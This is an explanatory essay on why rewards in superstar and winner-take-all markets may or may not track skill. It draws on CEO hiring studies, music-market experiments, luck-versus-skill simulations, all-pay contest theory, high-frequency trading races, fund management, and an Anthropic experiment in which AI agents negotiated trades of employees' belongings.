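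Cremers and Grinstein (2014), in *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?*, compared industries to test whether competition for talent explains how chief executives are paid. Managers' skills are probably easier to transfer in industries where firms hire more chief executives from outside, so competition for them should be stronger there. Pay for luck was more common in those industries. But if firm size affects pay through competition for talent, the link between size and pay should also be stronger there, and they found very little evidence that it was. They conclude that firm size may be a proxy for something other than talent.

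### Most firms promote their own managers

Assignment models assume that firms choose from one pool of candidates. In *The Market for CEOs*, Cziraki and Jenter (2020) examined where companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, found their new chief executives from 1993 to 2012. About 80% were insiders, meaning current or former employees or board members. Only 3.2% were already running another company, and those companies were typically a quarter to a third the size of the firm that hired them. The largest firms, which should have the most to gain from searching widely, chose insiders more often than the rest.

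This pattern could still fit the model. If large firms also attract the best deputies, the best candidate may often already work there, and outside offers can affect pay even when nobody moves. But Cziraki and Jenter think the pattern shows that knowledge of a particular firm and personal connections matter a great deal. If so, a firm's realistic alternative to its chief executive may be much worse than the next person in a national ranking, and pay depends partly on bargaining, which would make talent gaps inferred from pay unreliable.

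By contrast, a study of private-equity buyouts, also titled *The Market for CEOs*, found that more than 75% of the companies' new chief executives came from outside. Skills seem to transfer between firms more easily than the S&P 500 data suggest, at least where an owner with a large stake does the hiring.

Chief executives may also not fit a single ranking from best to worst. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) divides them into "leaders", who mostly hold high-level meetings across several functions, and "managers", who mostly meet individually with core departments. Firms with leaders performed better on average, but the paper estimates that the productivity gap comes from some firms having the wrong type, not from leaders being better everywhere. If so, the best person for one firm may not be the best for another, and a larger firm may pay more without getting someone better at the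 job in general.

### One person, one post

Autor notes that these models depend on posts being indivisible, so a firm can't combine two mediocre chief executives into one excellent one. If it could, the best manager would have no extra advantage from running the largest firm.

The models also depend on each person holding only one post. Suppose the best manager and the runner-up could each run all 500 firms at once, as an AI system with many copies might. The best manager could then charge only for the difference in skill between them, like Rosen's single seller. In Gabaix and Landier's calibration, that difference is worth about 0.00025% of firm value. The 500 firms would be worth about $42 trillion in total if Zipf's law held exactly, so the best manager would earn a premium of about $105 million, twice the $52.5 million that the top manager earns in the table. The other 499 managers would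 lose their posts, and total chief executive pay would fall from about $4.9 billion to little more than that premium.

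## When luck and popularity decide who comes first

Assignment models assume that firms know who the best manager is. If the top place often goes to someone other than the best competitor, a steep reward for coming first is only partly a reward for skill, and a competitor who improves may gain much less than the prizes suggest.

### Stars among equals

The economist Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that a market can produce superstars even when many artists are equally good. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) explains that people enjoy art more when they know more about it. They learn by experiencing the art, discussing it with friends and reading about it, and it is easier to find discussions and reading material when the artist is popular. Fans therefore prefer an artist whom other fans already follow.

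Suppose 100 fans each choose at random among ten equally good singers. The average singer gets ten fans, but by chance the most popular one will typically have about 15. If later fans all want the singer they can discuss with the most people, that singer gets all of them too. Artists sometimes try to influence the early choices. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to get onto a bestseller list.

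In Rosen's model, a single seller earns no rent when a rival is equally good. Adler's star can earn a large rent without being any better than the runner-up, because a fan who switched to a cheaper rival would save a little money but lose the chance to discuss the star with other fans.

Lex Borghans and Loek Groot objected in 1998 that equally promising artists would all spend money trying to become the star, which would reduce the star's income. Adler replies that each of many contenders has only a small chance of winning and so will spend little. If 100 equally good singers compete for a career worth $10 million, each will spend at most $100,000, so the winner keeps at least $9.9 million. Adler's argument holds for the winner's income, but the singers together might still spend the whole $10 million.

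Popularity also affects how people judge skill. Fans know a star's work much better than an unknown artist's, so they enjoy the unknown artist's work less and conclude that the artist is less talented. If Adler is right, audience ratings are poor evidence that stars are more talented, because fame raises their ratings as well as their income.

### One music market, run eight times

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would still have succeeded if its first listeners had chosen differently. To test this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a small music market and ran it several times (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006).

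The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used each song's share of downloads in this group as the measure of its quality. They assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

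The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and the gap was larger in the second version. Success was also harder to predict, as a song's market share differed more from one world to another than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied the most in market share.

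Quality still raised a song's success on average, and the fitted curve was more convex in the second version. Salganik and colleagues conclude that some of the convexity Rosen attributed to differences in quality comes from people following one another. For a band deciding whether to improve, copying makes the outcome more of a gamble, but it also appears to increase the average gain from having one of the very best songs. A band that cares only about its average result could still face rising returns to quality.

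In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) later gave 12,207 participants false information by inverting the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because some of the best songs recovered.

These experiments probably understate the influence of popularity, because the bands had no marketing or media coverage and participants couldn't discuss the songs. The experiments also measured quality as appeal to one group of young people, which may not be what a musician means by skill.

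Trading cards allow a cleaner measure of talent, because a card's strength is printed on it. *Untalented but successful* compares the strength of Pokémon cards with their sale prices, adjusting for rarity. Prices rose more and more steeply with strength, as Rosen would predict, but popularity also made some weak cards very expensive for a short time.

### A little luck in a large field

Luck can also make the most skilled competitor lose when people don't copy each other. The economist Robert Frank simulated contests in which skill made up 98% of each contestant's score and luck 2%. According to InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth*, the most skilled contestant won only 22% of the time among 1,000 contestants and 6% of the time among 100,000.

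In a simple model, each contestant has a skill score and a luck score, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the total is 98% skill and 2% luck. Luck can add at most two points to the total. Among 1,000 contestants, about 20 have skill within two points of the best, so any of them could win with enough luck. Among 100,000, about 2,000 are that close, and some of them will have nearly perfect luck. The most skilled contestant's luck averages only 50, so one of those rivals usually wins.

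If luck makes up a share *w* of the total and there are *N* contestants, the chance that the most skilled one wins is about

√(π(1 − *w*) / (2*wN*))

when the field is large. A hundred times as many contestants therefore cut the chance to a tenth.

| Contestants | Number close enough for luck to matter | Chance that the most skilled wins | Winner's average luck score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 74% | 63 |
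| 1,000 | 20 | 28% | 86 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 9% | 96 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 3% | 99 |

Frank's figures fall more slowly, so the exact numbers depend on the details of the simulation. In both versions, though, the most skilled person is less likely to win in a larger field. Frank writes that winning in a large field "requires that almost everything go right".

The same thing happens when there are several winners. R-bloggers' *The Success Paradox* (2022) describes a simulation based on NASA's 2017 astronaut class, in which 11 of more than 18,300 applicants were selected and went on to graduate. If luck makes up 5% of the total and the scores follow the simple version above, on average fewer than two of the 11 most skilled applicants would get a place.

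The winners are still extremely skilled. In the field of 100,000, the average winner has a skill score of about 99.97, and about 28 people are more skilled. This matters little to an organiser who wants a good winner, but the more skilled people get none of the prize.

In this field, someone with a skill score of 99 has practically no chance of winning, and someone with a perfect 100 has a chance of about 3%. If one contestant could go beyond the scale while everyone else stayed the same, a score of 101 would win about 52% of the time and a score of 102 more than 99% of the time. Luck decides the contest only among people who are close in skill, and a contestant far enough ahead can win without it. This depends on luck having an upper limit, as it does here. If luck has a long tail, as in the difference form, the lead has to be larger.

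### When the best results suggest luck

In Frank's contest, a higher total always suggests higher skill, but Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this isn't true in general. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, explains their two models. In one, each success makes the next more likely. People with exceptional skill are rare, and they already succeed so often that this helps them little. Moderately skilled people are much more common, and a few lucky early successes can carry some of them to the highest totals. The most successful people are then less skilled, on average, than those with slightly lower totals. The other model produces a similar result by adding random noise to performance.

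An invented example shows how noise can do this. Suppose half of a group of traders work in steady markets and half in volatile ones. Skill is normally distributed in both halves, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A trader's result is skill plus luck, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the steady markets and 3 in the volatile ones.

| Result | Share of these traders who work in volatile markets | Their average skill |
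|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

Traders in steady markets almost never reach a result of 4, so a result that high is mostly a sign that the trader works in a volatile market. A trader of average skill who moves to a volatile market has about a 9% chance of a result above 4, while one who stays in a steady market and improves by a full standard deviation has practically none. If a huge prize goes to the top result, a trader therefore gains more by taking more risk than by improving.

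The reversal depends on unequal luck or some similar feature of the market. If every trader faced the same normally distributed luck, average skill would keep rising with results. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, found in a related model that repeatedly removing poor performers can first raise the survivors' average skill and then lower it.

### Talent that nobody tries out

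Some people never reach the top because nobody gives them a first chance. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, studied industries in which talent shows only on the job and then becomes public knowledge. A firm that tries out novices pays for the ones who fail, but rivals soon bid up the pay of the ones who succeed. Novices can't solve this problem because they can't afford to pay for their own trials, and a promise to stay at low pay wouldn't bind them. Firms therefore compete for people whose ability they already know, even when it isn't very high.

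Suppose a novice's talent is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, one year on the job reveals it, and a career can last 16 years. The number of jobs is fixed. A firm that considers only next year's output will keep anyone above 50, because an average novice would produce 50. Average talent across all jobs is then about 72. If firms replaced everyone below 80, the average would rise to 80. Novices would hold more of the jobs, but the one novice in five who proved to be above 80 would stay for another 15 years.

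The people between 50 and 80 are the mediocre workers in Terviö's title. They fill jobs that could reveal new talent, and so raise the pay of known stars. A star with a talent of 100 earns a rent equal to the lead over the person a firm could hire instead. That lead is 50 when the alternative is an average novice and 20 when firms search properly, so more than half of the star's rent in this example comes from the industry's failure to look for others. For the same reason, Autor distinguishes in his lectures between talent that is scarce because little of it has been discovered and talent that is intrinsically scarce.

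Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, tested the idea with four decades of results for football managers. More than a fifth of the experienced managers clubs hired had shown less ability than the average recent novice. About 40% fell below the cutoff that would give the highest average ability in the long run. Replacing that 40% with novices would raise average ability by a modest 0.1 standard deviations.

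### Are the highest earners the cleverest?

Under all these mechanisms, the link between ability and success should weaken near the top. Sweden has good data for testing this, because nearly all young men used to take a cognitive test before military service. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, linked the scores of 59,000 men to their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40.

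Average cognitive ability scores rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the groups just below them. The researchers had predicted that scores would level off because they expected family background and early luck to matter more at the top. They found a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

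Within weeks, Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish data. Finland also tested its conscripts, and Terviö could follow 336,000 of them through all 11 years from age 35 to 45. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish curve closely resembled the Swedish one, but near the top it became steeper.

| Position in the Finnish earnings ranking | Average percentile on the cognitive test |
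|---|---|
| 80th percentile | about 60 |
| 90th percentile | about 68 |
| Top percentile | about 80 |

Terviö's full study, with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, added Norway and used data on more than 350,000 men from each country. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher in IQ than median earners, and scores rose most steeply among the highest earners, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

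Nobody has convincingly explained why Sweden looks different. Terviö suggests that high earners there may take more of their income in forms that don't count as wages, or that some future high earners didn't try hard on the test. In *IQ & Income*, persistentruminator suggests that cognitive ability becomes more important later in a career. But the main Swedish comparison already uses earnings around age 40, as the Finnish one does, so this can't fully explain the difference. The evidence against a plateau comes from two countries and much larger samples, so the plateau seems more likely to be particular to the Swedish data than a general rule.

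Even a real plateau wouldn't prove that extra cognitive ability stops raising earnings, because it shows the average ability of people at a given income, rather than how much people of a given ability earn. Take 10,000 men, of whom 400 are exceptionally able, 3,600 are fairly able and 6,000 are neither. Suppose their chances of reaching the top 1% of earners are 4%, 2% and 0.2%. The top 100 will contain 16 exceptional men, 72 fairly able ones and 12 others. An exceptional man is twice as likely as a fairly able one to get there, but most of the top 100 are only fairly able because there are so many more fairly able men.

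Terviö also plotted the Finnish data with earnings as the outcome. From the 15th to the 90th percentile of test scores, a man's earnings rank rose in nearly a straight line, then a little faster at the top. The steepening at the top was clearer in euros. Influences other than test scores could also matter a lot. If the test ranked men exactly as the labour market did, the top percentile of earners would have an average test percentile above 99, but the actual figure is about 80.

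Long-run studies of gifted children also measure ability first and then track what people achieve. Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* describes results from a review by Kimberley Ferriman Robertson, Stijn Smeets, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow. Among people who had ranked in the top 1% for mathematical ability at age 13, those with higher scores at that age went on to achieve more. On a normal curve, the top 1% starts about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, far above the level at which the Swedish curve flattened.

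Inventors show a similar pattern. Terviö cites Finnish research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that about 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

The findings on gifted children and Swedish earners conflict less than they first appear to, since accomplishments aren't the same as pay and a group can achieve a lot on average while many of its members have disappointing results. The forward-looking studies are evidence against the idea that cognitive ability stops helping beyond some threshold. They can't show how much of the gain comes from ability itself, because children who score highly may also have more ambition or more helpful parents. Test percentiles only rank people, so the steepening in the Finnish data doesn't show that each equal increase in ability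 adds more to earnings than the last.

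## What the winner keeps after rivals respond

Even a competitor who is clearly the best may keep little of the prize, because rivals respond by cutting prices or spending more on winning. How much the leader keeps then depends mostly on the gap to the next best competitor.

### Price competition leaves only the cost gap

Suppose two factories make identical bolts. It costs one factory $9.50 to make a box and the other $10. Buyers want a million boxes a year and always choose the cheaper seller. The second factory loses money at any price below $10, so the first can charge $9.99 and sell all million boxes. It takes in almost $10 million, of which about $500,000 is profit.

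The first factory's profit is the cost gap times the number of boxes, the same rule as for the rent of Rosen's single seller.

The rule holds only while the rival's cost is low enough to limit the leader's price. If the rival's cost were $30 and most buyers wouldn't pay more than $15, the leader would charge whatever price earned it the most, and a rise in the rival's cost wouldn't change that price. The rival keeps some customers if the leader can't produce enough for everyone, or if buyers care about more than price.

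This calculation leaves out what the first factory spent to lower its cost to $9.50. If that took a machine costing $400,000 a year, the factory nets $100,000. The other factory may have bought a new machine too and earned nothing from it.

### An auction in which everybody pays

Economists often model this kind of spending as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the prize but all bidders pay what they bid. Lobbying and research races resemble it, because the losers can't get their money back. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) describes how bidders behave when each knows how much the others value the prize. A stronger bidder values the prize more or, equivalently, finds effort easier.

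Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger side and 95 to the weaker. The weaker side will never bid more than 95, so the stronger could bid a fraction more, win for certain and keep almost 5. But if it always did so, the weaker side would bid nothing, and the stronger would be wasting its money. If the stronger side then cut its bid to 1, the weaker could win with a bid of 2. No fixed pair of bids is stable, so both sides have to vary their bids unpredictably.

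Each side bids at random in a way that leaves the other with no favourite bid between 0 and 95. If the weaker side bids *x*, it expects to net

95 × (chance that the stronger side bids less than *x*) − *x*

This is zero for every *x* if the chance is *x* / 95, which means that the stronger side's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 95. Its average bid is therefore 47.5. If the stronger side bids *x*, it expects to net

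100 × (chance that the weaker side bids less than *x*) − *x*

This equals 5 for every *x* if the chance is (5 + *x*) / 100. The weaker side therefore bids nothing 5% of the time, and otherwise its bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 95.

The stronger side wins the 5% of contests that the weaker side stays out of and half of the rest, so it wins 5% + 47.5% = 52.5% of the time. Its winnings average 52.5 and its bids average 47.5, so it nets 5 on average. The weaker side wins 47.5% of the time. Its winnings and its bids both average about 45.1, so it nets nothing on average.

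Between them they spend 92.6 on a prize worth at most 100, a loss economists call rent dissipation. *Rent Seeking*, a survey published by the research network CESifo, credits Gordon Tullock with recognising that such prizes waste resources, because people spend time and money competing for something that already exists.

The table keeps the prize worth 100 to the stronger side and varies its value to the weaker.

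| Value to the weaker side | Stronger side wins | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Stronger side nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 95 | 52.5% | 47.5 | 45.1 | 5 |
| 80 | 60% | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 50 | 75% | 25 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 90% | 10 | 2 | 80 |

The stronger side's net reward equals the gap between the two values. Its strength is the same in every row, but its net reward ranges from 0 to 80. A competitor therefore can't work out what its ability is worth in such a contest without knowing who else is in it.

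Against a given rival, then, a competitor's net reward is zero until its value matches the rival's, and after that it rises in a straight line. If the competitor doesn't know in advance which rival it will meet, its expected net reward follows a convex curve instead. Suppose the rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and both sides learn each other's value before bidding. On average, a competitor with a value of 50 nets 12.5 and one with a value of 100 nets 50, so the second 50 points of value add three times as much net reward as the first 50. With nine such rivals instead of one, the competitor at 100 nets only 10 on average, because the best of the nine is usually close behind.

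Even a competitor with a lot at stake may keep only the difference between its stake and its rivals'. Baye and his co-authors describe firms lobbying a regulator for a monopoly while a consumer group lobbies against them. Suppose the monopoly would earn $100 million. It would cost consumers that amount plus the value of the purchases they would no longer make, say $20 million. The consumer group is then defending $120 million, but on average it nets only $20 million, and the firms net nothing, however many of them take part.

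Large gaps discourage spending, as the last rows of the table show. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this to explain why few groups compete for most political favours and why they spend little compared with what the favours are worth. Rivals' spending therefore uses up most of the prize's value only when the leading contenders are nearly equal.

### A general rule for what each competitor nets

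*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) extends the result to contests with several identical prizes and competitors whose costs rise in different ways. Each competitor pays to achieve a score of its choice, and the highest scores win one prize each. A competitor's reach is the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were sure to win. With *m* prizes, the threshold is the (*m* + 1)th-highest reach, so with one prize it is the second-highest. A competitor's power is its profit from winning a prize with a score equal to the threshold.

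Siegel proved that, under two mild conditions, each competitor's expected net reward is the larger of its power and zero. Only the competitor who sets the threshold may have a power of exactly zero, and that competitor's net gain from winning must still be falling as its score reaches the threshold.

Suppose two firms compete for a $100 prize, and each point of score costs the first firm 95 cents and the second $1. The second firm can score up to 100 points before its costs exceed the prize, so its reach is 100 points. Winning with that score would cost the first firm $95 and leave it $5. That $5 is its power, and also what it nets on average. Together, the two firms spend $95 on average.

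If the first firm halves its cost per point from $1 to 50 cents, its net reward rises from $0 to $50. Halving the cost again adds only $25. So once a firm is ahead, its net reward rises more and more slowly with skill, measured as points per dollar, because the firm has already saved most of the money that competition from its rival would make it spend.

The rule also explains why price competition and the all-pay auction both leave the leader with the gap. A competitor's power doesn't depend on what it pays when it loses. In *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments* (2008), Siegel studied contests in which losers pay only a fraction of the cost of their scores. As that fraction shrinks towards zero, the most efficient competitor wins almost every time instead of 52.5% of the time, but it nets the same amount because it pays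 more when it wins.

Newcomers whose reach is below the threshold don't change the others' net rewards. An additional prize lowers the threshold, so everyone already competing does at least as well. But a more valuable prize can hurt the leader. Suppose a firm gets its first 40 points free and pays $2 for each further point, while its rival pays $1 for every point.

| Value of the prize | Threshold (points) | Cost to the leader of reaching it | Leader's net reward |
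|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 40 | $0 | $40 |
| $60 | 60 | $40 | $20 |
| $70 | 70 | $60 | $10 |
| $80 | 80 | $80 | $0 |

A richer prize draws the rival into spending more, and the leader can match that spending only at twice the price.

### Noise leaves something for both sides

The higher bid always wins in an all-pay auction, whereas spending more in Tullock's ratio contest only improves the odds of winning. The exponent *r* measures how strongly differences in spending affect those odds. Baye and colleagues note that the ratio contest becomes an all-pay auction as *r* grows without limit. The table applies both models to the same two competitors, who value the prize at 100 and 95.

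| Decisiveness (*r*) | Stronger side wins | Total spending | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 24.4 | 38.1 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 51.3% | 48.7 | 26.3 | 22.5 |
| 1.5 | 51.9% | 73.0 | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| Unlimited (all-pay auction) | 52.5% | 92.6 | 5 | 0 |

With *r* equal to 1, the stronger side nets more than five times what it gets in the all-pay auction, even though it wins slightly less often. An extra dollar changes the odds less in a noisy contest, so both sides spend less. At least when its rival is this close, the stronger side saves more from the lower spending than it loses by winning less often.

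Decisiveness does increase what the stronger side gains from its advantage. The difference between the two net rewards grows from 3.1 in the top row to 5 in the bottom row, where the weaker side is left with nothing. But the two sides' combined net reward is much smaller in the bottom row.

Competitors in a noisy contest also use up more of the prize as rivals are added. When *r* is 1 and all *n* competitors are equal, together they spend (*n* − 1) / *n* of the prize. That is half the prize with two competitors and 90% with ten, so ten competitors for a prize of 100 gain an average of 1 each after spending.

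### Races worth two pounds

High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade within tiny fractions of a second, compete in contests much like these. When a share index changes in Chicago, the prices traders have posted elsewhere for related shares are briefly out of date. The first firm to trade at an old price makes a nearly certain profit. Because exchanges process messages one at a time, one firm always comes first, even if several react to the same news almost at once.

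*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade, so researchers could not see who lost. The paper used every message between traders and the exchange, including the failures, for 43 trading days in 2015. It counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders at the same price, too close together for one to be reacting to another, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

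An average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). All the races in one share together lasted 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for about 22% of trading by value. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers gave the win to a trader whose message had arrived after the first loser's.

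A race was worth about £2 on average, and about a fifth of races lost money if Aquilina and colleagues valued the trade one second later. But they estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in total across British share trading and around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The global figure is extrapolated from London and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they define a race. It excludes futures, currencies and government bonds, where similar races take place.

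Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six won 82%. The most successful firm won 21% of races but was the first loser in another 18%, while the second won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. This seems to be a contest among a few nearly equal firms in which luck plays a large part, with everyone else too slow to compete.

Being slightly faster than rivals matters a great deal in high-frequency trading. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2018), by Matthew Baron, Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, found that differences in relative speed account for large differences in trading performance. Firms that moved up the speed ranking by upgrading their connections inside the exchange's data centre performed better afterwards.

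None of this shows what the winners keep, because the £2 is a gross reward and firms pay for speed whether or not they win. They buy microwave links between cities, space on the rooftops of exchanges and specialised hardware, and they hire expensive engineers. If race profits were spread evenly over races, the six leading firms would share about £49 million a year from British shares, or about £8 million each, before those costs. The firms can use the same equipment in other markets, so we can't tell from the British figures how much profit is left.

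Racing firms pay some of their winnings to the companies that sell them speed. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, argue that exchanges compete hard on trading fees but earn rents by selling these firms faster access. Those rents give exchanges a reason to keep a system in which races happen.

Spending on speed also does not enlarge the prize. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, summarises earlier work by Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim on two investments that follow the same American share index. The typical opportunity to trade on a price gap between them lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but it was just as profitable. The fastest firm in 2005 would have won almost nothing in 2011 without upgrading.

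The theory of all-pay contests suggests that nearly equal rivals should together spend most of the prize's value competing for it. But high-frequency trading didn't open up as one would expect if every firm could buy the same speed. The abstract of an earlier draft of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* reports that revenue was highly concentrated and stayed so over five years. New entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. The leaders may therefore keep a worthwhile profit, but revenue figures don't include costs, so they can't establish how much.

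### Where a fund manager's skill goes

Competition also removes most of an advantage in fund management, but there the customers lose it and the skilled manager keeps it. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed this in 2004 to explain a long-standing puzzle. Investors put money into funds with good records, yet good records seldom last, which seems to mean that either investors are irrational or managers lack skill.

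In Berk and Green's model, some managers can beat the market, but each extra dollar is harder to invest well. A manager has only so many good ideas, and large trades move prices against the fund. Investors learn about skill from past returns and keep adding money to a good fund until its expected advantage, after fees, disappears.

Suppose a manager can beat the market by 4% a year with a very small fund, and each additional $1 billion reduces that advantage by 1 percentage point. The manager charges 1%. Money flows in until the fund reaches $3 billion, when its advantage is 1% before fees and zero after them. Investors then earn what they would have earned in an index fund, and the manager collects $30 million a year. Someone looking only at the fund's later returns after fees would see no advantage, although the manager is as skilled as ever.

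The manager can do better with a fee of 2%, which attracts $2 billion and earns $40 million. For a manager who starts with an advantage of 2%, the best fee is 1%, which attracts $1 billion and earns $10 million. Twice the skill therefore brings four times the income, because the better manager charges twice the fee on a fund twice as large. Income is convex in skill, as it is for Rosen's performers, but investors earn no extra return at any level of skill.

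Managers keep the rent in this model because their skill is scarce and investors' money is plentiful. In the bolt market, the leader has to pass most of its advantage on to buyers because a rival is almost as efficient. A fund manager has no such rival offering the same ideas, and investors compete for a place in the fund.

If this is right, the returns that investors receive are a poor measure of skill. In 2015, Berk and Jules van Binsbergen instead multiplied each fund's advantage over comparable index funds, before fees, by the fund's size, which gives the dollars the manager takes from the market. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, in year-2000 dollars, and differences between funds lasted up to ten years. Most funds had negative estimated value added, but the skilled managers controlled most of the money, so active funds as a group added value.

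In 2022 Laurent Barras, Patrick Gagliardini and Olivier Scaillet corrected for estimation errors and found that a majority of funds add value. They also found that the best investment ideas are hard to apply to large sums, as Berk and Green assumed.

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, however, reported in 2010 that American share funds together roughly matched the market before costs, so their investors earned less than the market by about the amount of those costs. Berk and Green's model predicts that investors should break even after costs. Part of the disagreement arises because Berk and van Binsbergen compared funds with index funds that people could actually buy, whereas Fama and French compared them with theoretical portfolios that cost nothing to run. The evidence for lasting differences in skill looks fairly good, but it is less certain that ordinary investors earn as much as they would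 from an index fund.

### When an edge lasts

A competitor earns extra from an advantage only while it lasts. An advantage worth 5 a year brings in 50 over ten years if rivals don't narrow it. If they close half of the remaining gap each year, it brings in only about 10, even over a longer period. The same applies to an AI developer whose rivals quickly imitate each new model.

Secrecy slows imitation. The investment firm Renaissance Technologies is known for guarding its methods and has kept its Medallion fund closed to outsiders for many years. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about the firm, the fund returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Closing the fund also keeps out the money that, in Berk and Green's model, would have expanded it until its advantage was gone.

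A patent makes imitation illegal for a time, usually 20 years from the application. When a drug loses that protection, generic versions can sell for much less than the brand did. The US Food and Drug Administration estimated in 2019 that when a drug faces one generic competitor, the generic's price is 39% below the brand's earlier price. With two competitors the reduction is 54%, and with six or more it is over 95%. The original drug works as well as before, but its seller no longer has anything that rivals lack.

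Scale protects an advantage when a cheaper method has a large fixed cost. The machine that saves 50 cents a box and costs $400,000 a year pays for itself only above 800,000 boxes. A factory selling a million boxes will buy it, but one selling half a million won't, even if the design is public. This protection is weaker if the smaller factory can borrow enough to expand quickly, because it might then buy the machine hoping to take the leader's customers.

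The strongest position is one that rivals can't profitably challenge. Siegel describes three firms lobbying for a monopoly, one of which already has so much influence that the others would have to spend more than the monopoly is worth to overtake it. None of the firms spends anything, and the influential one keeps the whole prize.

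## How stronger AI agents have fared against weaker ones

Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments in which AI agents compete with each other for the same money. These agents are programs that use a language model to act on somebody's behalf, for example by haggling over a price. Comparing two levels of capability can show whether stronger agents earn more than weaker ones. Testing whether each further gain in capability earns more or less than the last takes at least three levels, and enough repetition to tell skill from luck.

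### A week of trading at Anthropic

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the company, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the goods included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting them.

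Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't learn how the runs differed, or which one was real, until they had answered a survey. The real run used only Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

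In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in fewer than six deals per run. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps were 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. If the two models were equally good, luck would produce gaps this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. Some individual gaps were much wider. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

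The two effects together imply the following prices, relative to a Haiku agent selling to another Haiku agent.

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus sells | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

If both sides upgrade to the stronger model, the price barely moves. The model gets its user a better price only while the other side lacks it, much as a faster connection helps a trading firm only until its rivals buy one too. Opus users might still gain from closing more deals, since a deal both sides want makes both better off.

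People with the weaker model did not notice that they were doing worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. 28 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

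Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the price estimates. It assigned models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus agents were better at finding promising trades, the estimates overstate their advantage in haggling.

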